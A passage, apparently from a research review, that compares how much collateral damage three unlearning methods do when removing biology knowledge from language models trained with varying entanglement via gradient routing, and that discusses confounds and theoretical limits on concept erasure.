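They then applied three unlearning methods to each model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, especially for tokens the model predicts confidently, while training normally on other text. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain text, and never on the biology text, while pushing the weights away from their original values.

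The comparison measures how much the loss on retained subjects rises by the time the loss on biology has risen by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, this increase was about 4 times smaller in the least entangled models than in the normally trained one. With weight divergence regularisation, it was about 1.3 times smaller, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The weighted gradient ascent result is the clearest. RMU did so little measurable damage to any of the models that even a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the less entangled group.

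The design rules out two explanations that earlier work couldn't: that the less entangled models had an easier set of articles to forget, and that they benefited from a better unlearning method. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of entanglement, though, because SGTM changes other things about a model, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. For example, SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which could make unlearning cleaner even if the representations overlapped as much as before.

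The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' complete model, trained with SGTM throughout, performed poorly on biology even before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues measured changes from each model's starting point, which corrects for some of this difference but not necessarily all. They also trained only one model at each level, so part of the difference between neighbouring levels could be due to chance. Still, the same broad pattern appeared across three quite different methods, which is good evidence that a model's internal structure affects how much damage unlearning does.

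Medicine, chemistry and environmental science were a harder test because the unlearning methods were not set up to protect them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

A developer who already knows they need to remove biology knowledge could delete the weights reserved for it. Lower entanglement would be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what they will need to remove. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) therefore groups the training text by meaning and uses gradient routing to train a separate block of weights on each group, before anyone has chosen what to remove.

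Some overlap may be impossible to train away because the subjects depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing might improve the trade-off. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) prove, under certain assumptions, that robustly erasing a concept from an image generator must damage other concepts, and that the minimum damage is proportional to their overlap with the erased one. None of the thirteen methods they tested both erased the target concept thoroughly and preserved neighbouring concepts well.
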